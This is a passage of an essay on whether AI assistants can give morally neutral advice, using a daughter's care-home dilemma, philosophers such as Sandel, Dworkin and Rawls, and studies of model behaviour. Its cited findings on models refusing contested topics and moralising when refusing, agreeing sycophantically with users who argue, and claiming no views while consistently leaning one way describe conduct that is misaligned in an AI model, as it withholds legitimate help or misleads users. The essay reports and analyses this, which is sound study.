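The assistant could also let her widen the range by asking for a view she knows is missing, such as a traditional Confucian one. But if she reveals her own opinion when she asks, the range may narrow instead. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with the range of claims in real online discussions, and found that models covered fewer perspectives when they had information about what the user believed. Developers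 would need to train models to add the view she asks for without dropping the others.

The most convincing reply is to promise neutrality only within a stated range. Patten describes this as downstream neutrality, and the regress doesn't refute it because the promise doesn't cover where the range ends. Sætra (2019) argues in *Teaching Controversial Issues* that the debate over criteria rests on false assumptions, and therefore favors a pragmatic approach to the teachers' version of the problem. An assistant can be pragmatic too, since the main tests agree about euthanasia and slavery. Where the tests disagree, the assistant could include any view that passes at least one serious test and say what people dispute about it.

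Suppose a religious woman's husband wants her to give up her job, and she asks whether she has to obey him. The assistant could explain why many people in her religion think she should, and why others read the same texts as asking husband and wife to defer to each other. It could add that it assumes she is free to refuse and that he may not threaten or hurt her. Someone who thinks she isn't free to refuse would call this answer biased. They would be right that it isn't neutral towards their view, and the developer should admit that it wasn't meant to be.

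## Is declining to take sides a moral stance?

An assistant can present several views without choosing between them, which many people would call neutral. But it can decline to choose in several ways, and at least one of them answers the question. Suppose the daughter asks whether it would be wrong to put her father in a care home when he always said he wanted to die in his own house.

### Four ways to decline

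| What the assistant does | What it might write | What it has to believe or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the topic | "I can't advise on family decisions like this." | Discussing the question isn't its job, or would do more harm than good |
| Describes the views | "Some people think his wish still binds you. Others think his comfort now is what counts." | These views deserve a hearing |
| Denies that there is a right answer | "There's no right or wrong here." | Anyone who thinks the move would be wrong is mistaken |
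| Withholds its view | "I lean one way, but I'd rather not influence you." | It does lean, and she is better off not knowing which way |

If her brother thinks that moving their father would be wrong, he could accept three of the four replies without changing his mind. The other, "There's no right or wrong here," contradicts him, though it may sound the kindest.

Researchers don't always distinguish refusing to answer from summarizing both sides fairly. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) counts an answer as declining if the system deflects, describes both sides or says it has no personal views. By this measure, GPT-5.5 takes a position in over 90% of its answers, and other systems do so less often.

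### Sandel on setting questions aside

In *Political Liberalism*, John Rawls wanted citizens to "bracket", or set aside, their moral and religious convictions when they settle basic political questions, so that people who disagree can cooperate with mutual respect. In a review with the same title, the American philosopher Michael Sandel (1994) agrees that cooperation is important, but asks why it should always matter more than the convictions people have set aside.

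Sandel's first case is abortion. Liberals often say that the government should take no position on when human life begins and should let each woman decide. But suppose the Catholic Church is right that human life begins at conception. Tolerance and women's equality would then have to outweigh what Sandel puts at 1.5 million deaths a year, and he thinks it isn't clear why they would. So whether it is reasonable to set the question aside depends largely on whether the Church is right. Sandel himself thinks an early abortion is morally different from killing a child, and he isn't arguing against abortion rights. But he thinks defenders of those rights need to argue for that difference.

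His other case is the 1858 debates between Stephen Douglas and Abraham Lincoln. Douglas wanted the national government to stay neutral on slavery and let the people of each territory decide, and he said he didn't care whether they voted it "up or down". Lincoln replied that only someone who saw nothing wrong in slavery could consistently say this. Douglas had a serious reason for neutrality, his fear of a civil war, but Lincoln thought even that didn't justify it.

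A defender of Rawls might say that American political culture treats all citizens as free and equal, which rules out slavery without appealing to religion or deep philosophy. Sandel answers that this argument works today but wouldn't have worked in 1858, when the Supreme Court had recently ruled that black Americans weren't citizens.

Douglas was deciding what the law should allow, which an assistant cannot do. An assistant that only describes the views on abortion presupposes much less than he did. But if it tells a woman that abortion is "a personal decision", it takes something like his position, because a Catholic would say the decision affects another person. It could instead tell her that the law where she lives leaves the decision to her, which a Catholic could accept as true.

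People who think abortion is killing seem to dislike balanced answers about it. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 disputed issues. The balanced answers gave each side a paragraph and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among people on the liberal side. One-sided answers scored about 0.75 with the side they favoured and below 0.5 with the other. On average, then, people rated balanced answers only slightly lower than answers favouring their own side, but on abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer. Stray and colleagues attribute drops like this to people who object to including the other side at all. The closing acknowledgement may also have contributed,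 because someone who thinks abortion is murder might not accept that the disagreement is reasonable.

### Dworkin on "no right answer"

In *Objectivity and Truth* (1996), Ronald Dworkin argued that "there is no right answer" is itself a moral claim. He imagined a dispute about abortion after doctors have found a serious abnormality in the fetus. One person says that abortion is forbidden and another says that it is required. A third person who says it is allowed but not required isn't neutral, because she thinks the other two are wrong. Dworkin thought that someone who says moral judgements can't be true or false isn't neutral either, because this view also implies that nobody should demand or oppose the abortion on moral grounds.

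Dworkin argued that when the arguments look evenly balanced, the modest response is "I don't know" rather than "there is no right answer". If I can't tell which side has the better case, that is reason enough to say I'm uncertain, but to say there is no answer, I need a reason to think that nothing could settle the question.

Dworkin thought people sometimes have a reason to say that a question has no right answer. He considered Picasso a greater artist than Braque, but he thought neither Picasso nor Beethoven was greater than the other, because he believed great artists in different traditions can't be ranked precisely. This is a view about art that other people can reject. Similarly, a utilitarian thinks there is a right answer to what Antigone should have done about her brother's burial, even if nobody knows it. Anyone who says there is no right answer has therefore rejected utilitarianism.

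The difference between "I don't know" and "there's no answer" can affect what people do. The Catholic Church tells people who are unsure whether a fetus is a person to oppose abortion in case it is. As Dworkin points out, this argument can't persuade someone who is convinced the question has no answer. In the same way, a daughter who is unsure whether her father's wish binds her might honor it to be safe. If an assistant persuades her that there is no right answer, she loses that reason to honor it.

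Moral sceptics disagree with Dworkin, and Tormin defends them in *A Reply to Ronald Dworkin's Critique of Moral Skepticism*. A sceptic can say that rejecting all moral claims is not itself a moral claim, just as denying that witches exist is not a claim about which witches are dangerous. This may be right, but it doesn't make the assistant's reply neutral. "There's no right or wrong here" depends on a disputed theory about morality in general if the sceptics are right, and on a disputed view about fathers and promises if Dworkin is right.

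### Silence and the stronger side

Critics also say that silence favours whichever side is already stronger. Douglas's neutrality suited slaveholders, since slaves had no vote in the territories. If the daughter's husband and brother both want the care home, and the assistant won't discuss her father's wish, they will probably get their way.

Whether silence helps the stronger side depends partly on what the assistant would otherwise have said and, as with any claim about neutral effects, on the baseline. A model that learned from what most people write may agree with the majority, in which case the minority is better off if the model keeps quiet. The objection that silence helps the stronger side is also much stronger against refusing the topic than against describing the views. A refusal leaves the daughter with only the arguments her family has given her, while a good description may give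 her a better case for her father's wish than any she has heard.

Staying neutral can hurt a cause that needs active support. *The overlooked threat of democratic neutrality in the USA* points out that survey researchers often count people who neither support nor reject undemocratic practices as opposing them. If democracy depends on people objecting when someone breaks the rules, people who are neutral about violations don't provide much protection.

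### Reasons that come from a role

A judge who won't say what she thinks of abortion keeps quiet so that people on both sides can trust her rulings. She isn't claiming that the question has no answer or doesn't matter. A civil servant who has to work for whichever party wins the next election has a similar reason to keep quiet. Some AI developers have written this kind of professional reticence into their rules. It is a stance about how to do the job, and people on both sides of the abortion debate can accept it, since any of them might have to appear before a judge who privately disagrees with them.

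The University of Chicago's *Kalven Report* (1967), written by a committee under the law professor Harry Kalven, is the best-known statement of such a norm for an institution. The report argued that a university exists to discover and teach, and that its members must be free to disagree. It concluded that there should be "a heavy presumption" against the university taking collective positions, because it can't do so without overriding the minority. The report denied that this showed indifference or a lack of courage, since the university would be "the home and sponsor of critics" and leave the criticism to its members.

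The argument only partly fits an AI assistant. Chicago's professors can say what they like, so people on campus hear plenty of opinions even when the university gives none. The daughter may be talking only to the assistant. But the committee also said the university must provide a forum for "searching and candid discussion". A developer that followed this example would have its assistant explain the rival views in detail and wouldn't let it refuse to discuss the topic.

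Stray and colleagues give a reason for restraint that people on both sides could accept. They think the point of neutrality is to keep the trust of people who disagree, and they would rather have one source that everyone trusts than a separate trusted source for each hostile group. They think some widely used AIs should be neutral, but not that every AI has to be.

Having millions of users isn't in itself a reason for an assistant to withhold its opinions, because its silence would also extend to millions of conversations. If everyone in 1858 had used one assistant that kept quiet about slavery, it would have missed millions of chances to speak against slavery. A better argument for restraint is that if an assistant persuades nearly everyone of something false, few people will be left to notice the mistake. This argument supports reticence on questions where the developer could easily be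 wrong, but it is a poor reason to stay silent about slavery.

### When a role is no longer a good enough reason

The Kalven committee allowed two exceptions to university neutrality. A university should defend itself when someone threatens its mission. When it acts as an owner or employer, it may have to consider whether its conduct is incompatible with "paramount social values". George Stigler, an economist on the committee, rejected the second exception. He thought the university should behave honourably but never use its property to promote moral or political values.

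Students later tested this by asking the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in Sudan, whose government was committing genocide in Darfur. Jamie Kalven, the chairman's son, wrote in the student newspaper that his father's report provided the framework for the debate. The university could avoid giving an opinion on Darfur, but it had to either keep the shares or sell them. An assistant that acts for people is in a similar position. It can decline to say whether the care home is wrong, but if the daughter asks it to book the room, it has to either book it or not.

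Lemuel Shaw, the chief justice of Massachusetts, faced a much harder case in 1851. He opposed slavery but refused to free Thomas Sims, who had escaped from it in Georgia, because he thought the law didn't let him. Many lawyers accepted this reason, but Sims had no say in it. A reason for silence should therefore be acceptable to the people who have to live with the result, as well as to the two sides of the argument. The father might accept the assistant's reticence if his daughter had heard the case for his wish, but he would have good grounds to object if the assistant had refused to discuss his wish.

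Sandel's problem applies here too, because a developer whose assistant condemns slavery but won't take a side on the care home decision has decided that only the second question is open. That is a moral judgement, but a much less demanding one than the daughter has to make. The developer can know that none of the options for her father is like slavery without knowing which is best.

### Silence from a model that leans

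A model leans toward one side of a question if it reliably gives that side's answer when it answers at all. *MillStone* (2025) tested nine models with neutrally worded questions about contested issues. On 21 of the issues, nearly all the models' answers supported the same side. Refusals clustered on a few subjects, reaching 77% on American socialism and 74% on reparations for slavery.

Models also tend to stop withholding their opinions when users argue for a position. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), simulated users discussed 38 topics with each model. When users asked directly for the model's opinion, Llama 4 Maverick refused in 30% of conversations and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 9%. When users argued for a position, refusals fell to 1% or less for every model, and the models often agreed with them. A model that withholds its opinion from people who ask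 for it but agrees with anyone who argues would probably lose the trust of people on both sides.

A model that doesn't disclose its lean can also mislead people. People know that a judge has private opinions, but many probably assume that a machine has none. If a model consistently favors one side, saying "I don't have personal views" encourages that assumption. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes a similar suspicion about liberals who defend abortion rights without saying that religious conservatives are wrong. Since most liberals do think religious conservatives are wrong, their claim not to rely on that belief "looks phony". A lean does little harm if it never affects the answer, but when an assistant puts its preferred view first and then says it takes no side, the lean is harder to notice.

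Developers have a commercial reason not to disclose a model's lean. In an experiment in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a strong warning that the model was biased slightly reduced people's trust in AI chatbots generally and made them less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions.

People are often suspicious of a refusal to take sides, at least from other people. *When and Why "Staying out of It" Backfires* (Silver and Shaw, 2022) reports 11 experiments with 4,383 participants. In one, participants read about a judge, a businessman or a politician who was asked about a divisive issue in public and said that it was "very complex" and that they couldn't take a side. Participants then guessed the speaker's real opinion, from −3 (strongly liberal) to 3 (strongly conservative). The average guess was 1.11 when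 the audience was liberal and −0.89 when it was conservative, so participants assumed that the speaker secretly disagreed with the audience. They assumed this even about the judge, though judges have a well-known reason to keep quiet. Across the experiments, participants often trusted someone who declined to take sides less than someone who openly disagreed with them, but not if they thought the person declining sincerely held a middle position or had nothing to gain by hiding an opinion.

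Chatbots that describe both sides seem to earn more trust. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), about 80 people talked to a chatbot that was balanced, agreed with them or opposed them. Their average trust was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the agreeing one and 4.56 for the opposing one. This result doesn't contradict Silver and Shaw, because the balanced chatbot gave people arguments and the judge gave them nothing.

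Refusals are different, because models often moralise when they refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that models refuse firmly, give ethical reasons and do little to soften the refusal. Recent models also apologise less than earlier ones. Such a refusal expresses a moral stance, because it presents the request as wrong. According to *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), how a model responds to a request can change users' ethical judgements.

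### Do AI models admit indecision?

If Dworkin is right, an assistant that finds the arguments evenly balanced should say that it doesn't know. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do anything like this. Models were given two patients who needed the same kidney and differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and could choose either patient or flip a coin. People used the coin fairly often in most scenarios, while models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but still much less than people.

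The researchers then replaced the coin with other ways of not choosing, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information". Models still rarely chose them. But these options mean different things. Someone who asks for more information is uncertain, while someone who flips a coin may be sure that the fair thing is to give both patients an equal chance. Part of the gap between people and models could therefore be a disagreement about fairness.

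Training changed how often models declined to choose more than it taught them when to decline. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The models had never chosen to flip a coin before training, but often did afterwards. Over 60% of their coin flips came in cases where people had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where people had flipped. The larger models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

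Some models are much more willing than others to hand a decision to someone else. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had models predict a person's choice and then either act on the prediction or pass the decision to a human. On ordinary tasks such as predicting loan approvals, four of the eight models tended to pass the decision on even when their predictions were right about 90% of the time.

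A well-calibrated model should hand a decision to a human when its confidence is below 1 − *c*/*w*, where *c* is how bad it is to ask and *w* is how bad it is to make a mistake. If a mistake is four times as bad as asking, the model should ask whenever it is less than 75% confident. In practice, models' thresholds varied widely. GPT-5-mini tended to act once its accuracy was above about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same company, tended to act only above about 91%. So how readily an assistant declines to decide may depend more on the model than on how hard the question is.

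In the kidney test, the models had nobody to pass the decision to, which may be why they so rarely declined to choose. An assistant advising the daughter can always leave the decision to her, so it could seem suitably modest without ever telling her that it found the question hard.

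## Does helping someone reflect presuppose a theory of good reasoning?

An assistant can't help anyone reason better without some idea of what better reasoning is, and people disagree about that as well as about values. This applies even if the assistant won't tell the daughter what to do and only checks which option fits the values she already has, or questions her until she knows what she thinks. Such help looks like a safer kind of neutrality than choosing the right list of views to present, because the conclusion would be hers.

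### An adviser that applies her values

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes an AI adviser because people often fall short of their own standards. For example, someone who cares about animals might buy the wrong eggs because she has no time to research farms. The adviser would take her principles, gather the facts and tell her which option fits them best. Its advice would always take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this", which doesn't imply that the principles are right. If a user hadn't worked out her principles, the adviser would ask her about cases and infer rules from her answers. She could also choose a ready-made version, such as one set up by Catholic experts.

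Before this adviser could help the daughter, its designers would have to make several decisions for her. Suppose she enters "keep promises" and "don't neglect your own life". Neither principle covers a promise her father has forgotten, so the designers have to decide how the software fills the gap. They would also choose the cases if the software infers her rules from cases. Giubilini and Savulescu also want a panel of moral experts to install basic "moral filters", so that the adviser never recommends killing or stealing. Most people would accept that, but the panel would be taking a side on assisted dying by installing a filter against killing. The adviser would also be dispassionate. It could recommend compassion, but its designers see emotion mainly as a source of error. The daughter may instead think her guilt about the care home is how she recognises a duty.

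Giubilini and Savulescu want the adviser's neutrality to be temporary. They think ethical relativism is indefensible, and they describe an adviser that works from each user's values as a first step away from it. Ideally, they write, the AI would be a moral adviser "and perhaps even persuader". A user who thought such an AI only applied her own values would have good reason to feel misled.

This design seems fine for buying eggs. It is much less useful to the daughter, because the adviser takes her principles as its input, and she needs help before that step, since she doesn't know what they require. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* similarly objects that people's values often change and that people don't always recognise the values they hold.

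### An assistant that asks questions

Francisco Lara raises a different objection in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021). He argues that once users of such an adviser have entered their values, they can only accept or reject its advice, and that because they don't need to understand the reasoning, they don't get better at it. He and Jan Deckers had proposed a Socratic assistant in 2020, which Lara developed under the name SocrAI. The user offers a tentative answer, and the assistant asks whether the facts are right, what a vague word means, whether the argument is valid, and how the main ethical theories would treat the question. It also helps the user imagine how other people think and feel, without requiring sympathy for them. Lara worried that conversation with such software would be slow and clumsy, which is no longer a problem.

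Lara considers the assistant neutral about substantive values because its standards are only procedural. But its designers still have to decide what needs questioning. The assistant could ask the daughter to defend a duty ("Why do you think you owe him that?") or a freedom ("Why do you think your job can come first?"). It could ask both questions, but some people would object to each. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. Williams thought the man would have "one thought too many" if he stopped to consider whether morality permits him to choose her. Similarly, a daughter who takes her father in without asking why may not be reasoning badly.

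Some of the procedural standards also depend on more moral theory than they appear to. Lara and Deckers wanted the assistant to notice when someone appeals to everyone's happiness in one argument and to respect for individuals in another, and then to ask for a higher principle that reconciles them. Followers of W. D. Ross, who thought we have several basic duties and no master principle, would see nothing to reconcile. Lara also holds that moral values must be justifiable from an impersonal standpoint that gives everyone's beliefs and interests equal consideration. An impartial theory can justify duties to parents, perhaps because old people do better when their own children look after them, but many Confucians would say that these duties are basic and don't need that justification.

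Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, think that Lara's assistant isn't much like Socrates, who had opinions and was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". They would rather have several AI mentors, each trained in one tradition, that argue with the user and with each other. The daughter might talk to a virtual Confucius and a virtual Epictetus. Like Rebelo's proposal that assistants declare their commitments, this would let her see where each argument comes from. But she would still need a way to judge the arguments. Volkman and Gabriels would measure her progress as they would a philosophy student's, by clarity, cogency, profundity and sensitivity. Epictetus, a Stoic, might care more about whether she had stopped worrying about things she can't control.

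### Reflective equilibrium

Giubilini and Savulescu say that their adviser would help people reach reflective equilibrium, and Lara's standards draw partly on the same idea. Rawls proposed it as a method for moral philosophy, and Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, calls it the dominant one in the field. It goes roughly like this:

1. Collect your moral judgements, about particular cases or about general matters.
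2. Set aside any that you made while badly informed or upset, or with something to gain or lose.
3. Look for principles that fit the remaining judgements and explain them.
4. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, revise one of them.
5. Consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories about other things, such as personal identity.
6. Keep going until everything fits together.

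In narrow reflective equilibrium, you find principles that match your initial judgements, correcting those judgements only slightly. Wide reflective equilibrium also includes step 5, and it can change your mind about almost anything.

An assistant that used this method would have to make several choices that the method leaves open, including which judgements to begin with. Step 2 would exclude nearly everything the daughter thinks about her own father, since she is upset and stands to lose something whichever option she chooses. She would have to rely on her views about other people's fathers, although her closeness to her own may be what lets her see what he needs. Rawls also allowed people to discard judgements they weren't confident about. Knight objects with the example of someone on the far right who feels slightly drawn to equality. If he discards that judgement because he isn't confident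 about it, he loses the one most likely to change his mind.

Another question is whether principles or judgments about cases should give way when they conflict. Giubilini and Savulescu describe a utilitarian whose adviser tells him to give away half his income. He might settle on giving a third, abandon utilitarianism, or decide that his reluctance was selfish and give half. The method permits all three, so the assistant's next question could easily determine which he chooses.

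Appeals to scripture and tradition are harder still to handle. In 1951 Rawls excluded judgements reached by consciously applying a principle, though he later dropped this rule, as *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007) points out. "The commandment says to honour my father, so I should take him in" wouldn't count as a starting judgement under the 1951 rule, but it could under the later version. *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* proposes using public opinion as a source of judgements about cases, because it is less tainted by commitments to principles. A believer might reply that her commitment is what makes her judgement worth having. The assistant also has to decide whether to treat her priest's advice as a reason in itself or only as a claim for her to examine.

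Finally, someone has to decide when to stop reflecting. Rawls thought we should ideally consider every plausible principle and all the arguments for it, but doubted that anyone could. If an assistant stops when the daughter seems satisfied, it will tend to stop at whatever conclusion she was hoping for.

### The same daughter, two conclusions

The order of the questions can matter as much as any of this. Suppose her father would be equally calm in his own house with a carer and in a care home, but the care home is slightly safer and cheaper. The assistant asks her about two other families:

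- A man asked his children to scatter his ashes at sea. They could leave the ashes in a cupboard, and he would never know.
- A woman who despised television made her children promise never to put her in front of one. She now has dementia, has forgotten this, and loves watching it.

The daughter thinks that the first family should scatter the ashes and that the second should leave the television on.

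| | Ashes first | Television first |
|---|---|---|
| The principle she draws | A wish can bind us even if the person will never know whether we kept it | Once someone has forgotten a wish, we should go by how they feel now |
| What it implies for her father | Keep him at home | Choose the care home, since he'd feel the same and be safer |
| How she fits in the other case | A wish gives way if keeping it would make the person unhappy | The dead have no feelings to go by, so their wishes still count |
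| Her conclusion | He wouldn't be unhappy at home, so his wish stands | He is alive and has feelings, so the care home is still right |

She has the same facts and the same opinion of both families in each column. Each time, she sensibly revises her principle by adding a small qualification to handle the awkward case. Her two final positions are both coherent and differ only about her father. The assistant has told her nothing false and made no recommendation.

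People do reason like this, including experts. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which moral dilemmas were presented influenced professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

An assistant could reduce the problem by describing both families before asking for a principle, and then pointing out that two principles fit. The daughter would then know she still had a choice to make. Developers could also run the conversation in both orders with simulated users and count how often the conclusion changes. But somebody would still have picked those two families, and a third story, about a man who begged to go home every evening, might have moved her more than either.

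### Coherent and still wrong

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that someone could follow the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly and still end up with an absurd view. They imagined a person whose considered judgements include the belief that we are morally required to kill people at random occasionally. He can reach reflective equilibrium by adjusting his other views to fit this belief, but that doesn't make the belief any more reasonable. They concluded that the method needs starting judgements that are already justified, which means that much of the important work happens before anyone applies it.

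Defenders mostly refuse to add such a requirement. Knight explains that they see deciding what counts as justified as part of the reflection, so nobody should settle it in advance. *In defense of reflective equilibrium* (2013) says that critics who see the method as navel-gazing have misunderstood it. That may be a good defence for philosophers, who hear objections from colleagues, but a son who talks only to an assistant may not hear any. Suppose he sincerely believes confused old people have no claim on anybody. If the assistant only makes him more consistent, it may talk him out of his occasional visits, but if it challenges his starting point, it relies on its own view of which judgements are sound. Giubilini and Savulescu's filters would stop the random killer but probably not the son.

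Volkman and Gabriels see a general dilemma here. An assistant that works only from people's existing values respects pluralism but does little to improve them, while one that pushes particular values ends up telling anyone who disagrees what to do.

A natural answer is that the daughter should do what an ideal version of herself would want, one who knew all the facts and had thought about them for as long as she liked. The assistant's job would then be to bring her closer to that person. One of Joe Carlsmith's main worries about this idea, in "On the limits of idealized values" (2021), is that there are many such versions. One might have spent a year working in a care home, another might have nursed both parents until they died, and a third might have read so much philosophy that the daughter would barely recognise her. They could all be well informed and still disagree, and the daughter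 can't pick the most ideal one without already having a standard for what counts as an improvement.

Carlsmith still thinks reflection can be useful, because people can make mistakes by the standards they already hold and can choose to give some of their possible selves authority. But he thinks those selves can't make the choice for us unless they happen to agree. If he is right, an assistant that offers to show the daughter what she "really" values is promising too much, because the answer may depend partly on how the assistant helps her look for it.

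### How researchers grade moral reasoning

Developers who want to train a model to reason well about ethics need a way to score its reasoning, which requires a more explicit account of good reasoning than a conversation does. Most tests have avoided this problem by scoring verdicts instead. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated language models' moral competence. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer, often from crowdworkers. Only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, and only three tested whether a model could recognize that it needed more information. The last gap is serious, because a good adviser would ask the daughter several questions before discussing any principles.

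Snoswell and colleagues think that most moral problems of any complexity have no correct answer that a test could use, because reasonable people disagree about them. They would instead check whether a model is reasonable, which for them means four things:

- Its verdicts fall within an acceptable range.
- It supports them with adequate reasons.
- It is consistent across morally similar situations.
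- Its mistakes are reasonable ones.

They defend this standard by arguing that people who disagree can still cooperate with someone who meets it. The argument comes from Rawls and has the same difficulties as his. Somebody has to set the acceptable range, which restarts the regress about reasonableness, and decide which situations are morally similar. Traditionalists and reformers would disagree about whether starting a policy is morally similar to keeping one. Snoswell and colleagues seem to accept this, since they say there are many good theories of moral reasoning and no definitive way to choose between them. They want researchers to build tests around several of these theories.

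MoReBench, which Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues released in 2025, partly achieves this. It pairs 1,000 moral scenarios with over 23,000 expert criteria for what good reasoning should include or avoid. Models get credit for identifying moral considerations, weighing trade-offs and giving practical recommendations. These criteria describe a consultant reasonably well, but a facilitator who deliberately recommends nothing would presumably lose marks. So might someone who thinks a promise to a parent shouldn't be traded off against other considerations. A separate set of 150 examples tests whether models can reason within five ethical theories, all from Western philosophy.

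Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, set out their theory in the most detail. They divide moral reasoning into two steps. A model first turns an abstract value into a precept for the situation, then checks whether the consequences of each action satisfy or contradict that precept. In the daughter's case, loyalty might become "keep him in the house he chose", and care might become "keep him safe". The care home contradicts the first precept and satisfies the second. The scheme has no step for deciding between them, which keeps it fairly neutral about the final choice but leaves out the part the daughter finds difficult.

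Human judges rated arguments for precepts on a five-point scale from unconvincing to convincing, and arguments for applying precepts as correct or incorrect. Galatolo and colleagues then tested how well models matched these ratings. The best accuracy was 42% for deriving precepts and 71% for applying them, and they conclude that deriving precepts is harder for models. But random guessing would score about 20% on the first task and 50% on the second, so the best models beat chance by about 21 points on both.

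The researchers also had models write their own arguments, and here the models mostly did worse at deriving precepts. But another AI model graded these arguments, and it had agreed with the human judges only 75% of the time. Gemma 3's 98% score on applying precepts is therefore mostly evidence that Google's model writes arguments the grader accepts.

Even a perfect grader would have copied the outlook of eight people with at least graduate-level education. In one example argument, the value is sanctity, the precept is to uphold the sanctity of life, and a doctor who helps a dying patient end his life violates that precept. Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* that respect for the sanctity of life can also support letting people die by their own convictions. A judge who agreed with him might reasonably give the argument a lower score. Galatolo and colleagues also left out "reasoning models",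 which write out their thinking before they answer, because they thought the written thinking resembled a stream of consciousness more than proper reasoning. Their theory of good reasoning therefore determined which models they tested as well as how those models scored.

### Standards that nearly everyone shares

Defenders of neutral reflection can reasonably admit that an assistant needs standards but insist on minimal ones, such as consistency, factual accuracy and noticing who is affected. Nearly everybody accepts these, including people who have never heard of reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* (2003) describes checking our judgements against one another as something that many, perhaps all, of us already do. For anything further, the assistant can use the person's own standards.

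This works best for facts. If the daughter wrongly believes that care homes never let residents go out, she will want to be corrected, whatever she thinks about promises. Pointing out who is affected works nearly as well, as long as the assistant only mentions people and leaves her to decide how much they count. It gets harder when people disagree about who can be affected. If someone thinks that her dead mother would be ashamed of her, the assistant may still leave her mother out when it lists the people affected.

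Volkman and Gabriels argue that consistency isn't always good, citing killing in self-defence and Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat. Neither example is strong evidence, because a consistent person can have a rule with exceptions or think that some laws deserve to be broken. A better example is a daughter who believes that she must keep her promise and that she must not abandon her own children to keep it. If she can't do both, she may be in a tragic situation without having made a mistake. An assistant should point out a contradiction, but it shouldn't treat every conflict between duties as a contradiction and press her to drop a duty.

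Lara, who defends thin standards, says they would rule out many of the most widely accepted moral positions. If so, people who hold those positions may doubt that the standards are neutral. Their complaint is weak when a position rests on a factual error they would want to correct. It is stronger when the assistant finds their concept of honour too vague, because a concept can guide people well for centuries without a precise definition.

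The more promising half of the reply is that the assistant can take the rest from the person's own standards. It could ask the daughter how she usually settles questions like this. She might pray, talk to an aunt, make a list or wait a week to see if she feels the same. The assistant can help with any of these, for example by suggesting what to ask the aunt. But it probably can't tell from her standards whether to begin with the ashes or the television, so it should still show her both. Her standards may also be bad, as the son's are, and then the assistant has to fall back on its own.

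Some people have standards that rule out this kind of reflection altogether. Lara concedes that his assistant will suit only those who share, to some extent, Socrates's belief that an unexamined life isn't worth living. A daughter who regards doubts about her duty as a temptation won't want an assistant to explore them with her. The assistant can respect that by offering to question her reasoning and accepting a refusal, and it gives up very little by doing so.

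Her brother is harder to accommodate, since he may make such decisions by calling the family together. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that people could share their adviser with those close to them, so that it takes other people's values into account too. That would give her brother a say, but somebody would have to decide how much weight his values should get relative to hers.

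## Can weighing rival moral theories give neutral advice?

An assistant could give several moral theories some weight and work out which option does best overall, rather than siding with one theory. Philosophers have developed methods like this for moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what matters rather than about the facts. Just as people who aren't sure whether it will rain can still decide sensibly whether to take a coat, someone who isn't sure whether an old promise binds her may be able to decide sensibly where her father should live.

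These methods assign each theory a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and use a rule to combine what the theories imply. Philosophers have proposed several rules, and the daughter's answer would depend on which one her assistant used. The methods can still sound neutral because each theory's influence depends on how plausible it is. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe their version as a "value-neutral crucible" for compromise.

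### One choice, three answers

Suppose she takes three theories seriously. On the welfare theory, she should choose whatever keeps her father safest and most comfortable. On the autonomy theory, she should follow his lifelong wish. On the filial duty theory, children should take their parents in. The table gives her credence in each theory and a score for how choiceworthy each option is under that theory. The numbers are only for illustration.

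| Theory | Credence | A: care home | B: his home, with a carer | C: her home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 0.40 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 0.35 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Filial duty | 0.25 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

The simplest rule is to follow the theory with the highest credence. Here that is the welfare theory, so under this rule she should choose A, even though she thinks the theory is more likely to be wrong than right.

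The most popular rule among philosophers is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend at book length in *Moral Uncertainty*. If *p*ᵢ is her credence in theory *i* and *u*ᵢ(*a*) is the score that option *a* gets on that theory, then:

expected choiceworthiness of *a* = Σ *p*ᵢ × *u*ᵢ(*a*)

- A: 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 4
- B: 0.40 × 6 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 = 8.4
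- C: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.25 × 100 = 26.4

C wins easily, but 25 of its 26.4 points come from a single number, the 100 in the bottom row.

To stop a theory from winning just because its numbers are bigger, the assistant could rescale the scores first. Range rescaling gives each theory's worst option 0 and its best option 1:

rescaled score = (*u*ᵢ(*a*) − lowest *u*ᵢ) ÷ (highest *u*ᵢ − lowest *u*ᵢ)

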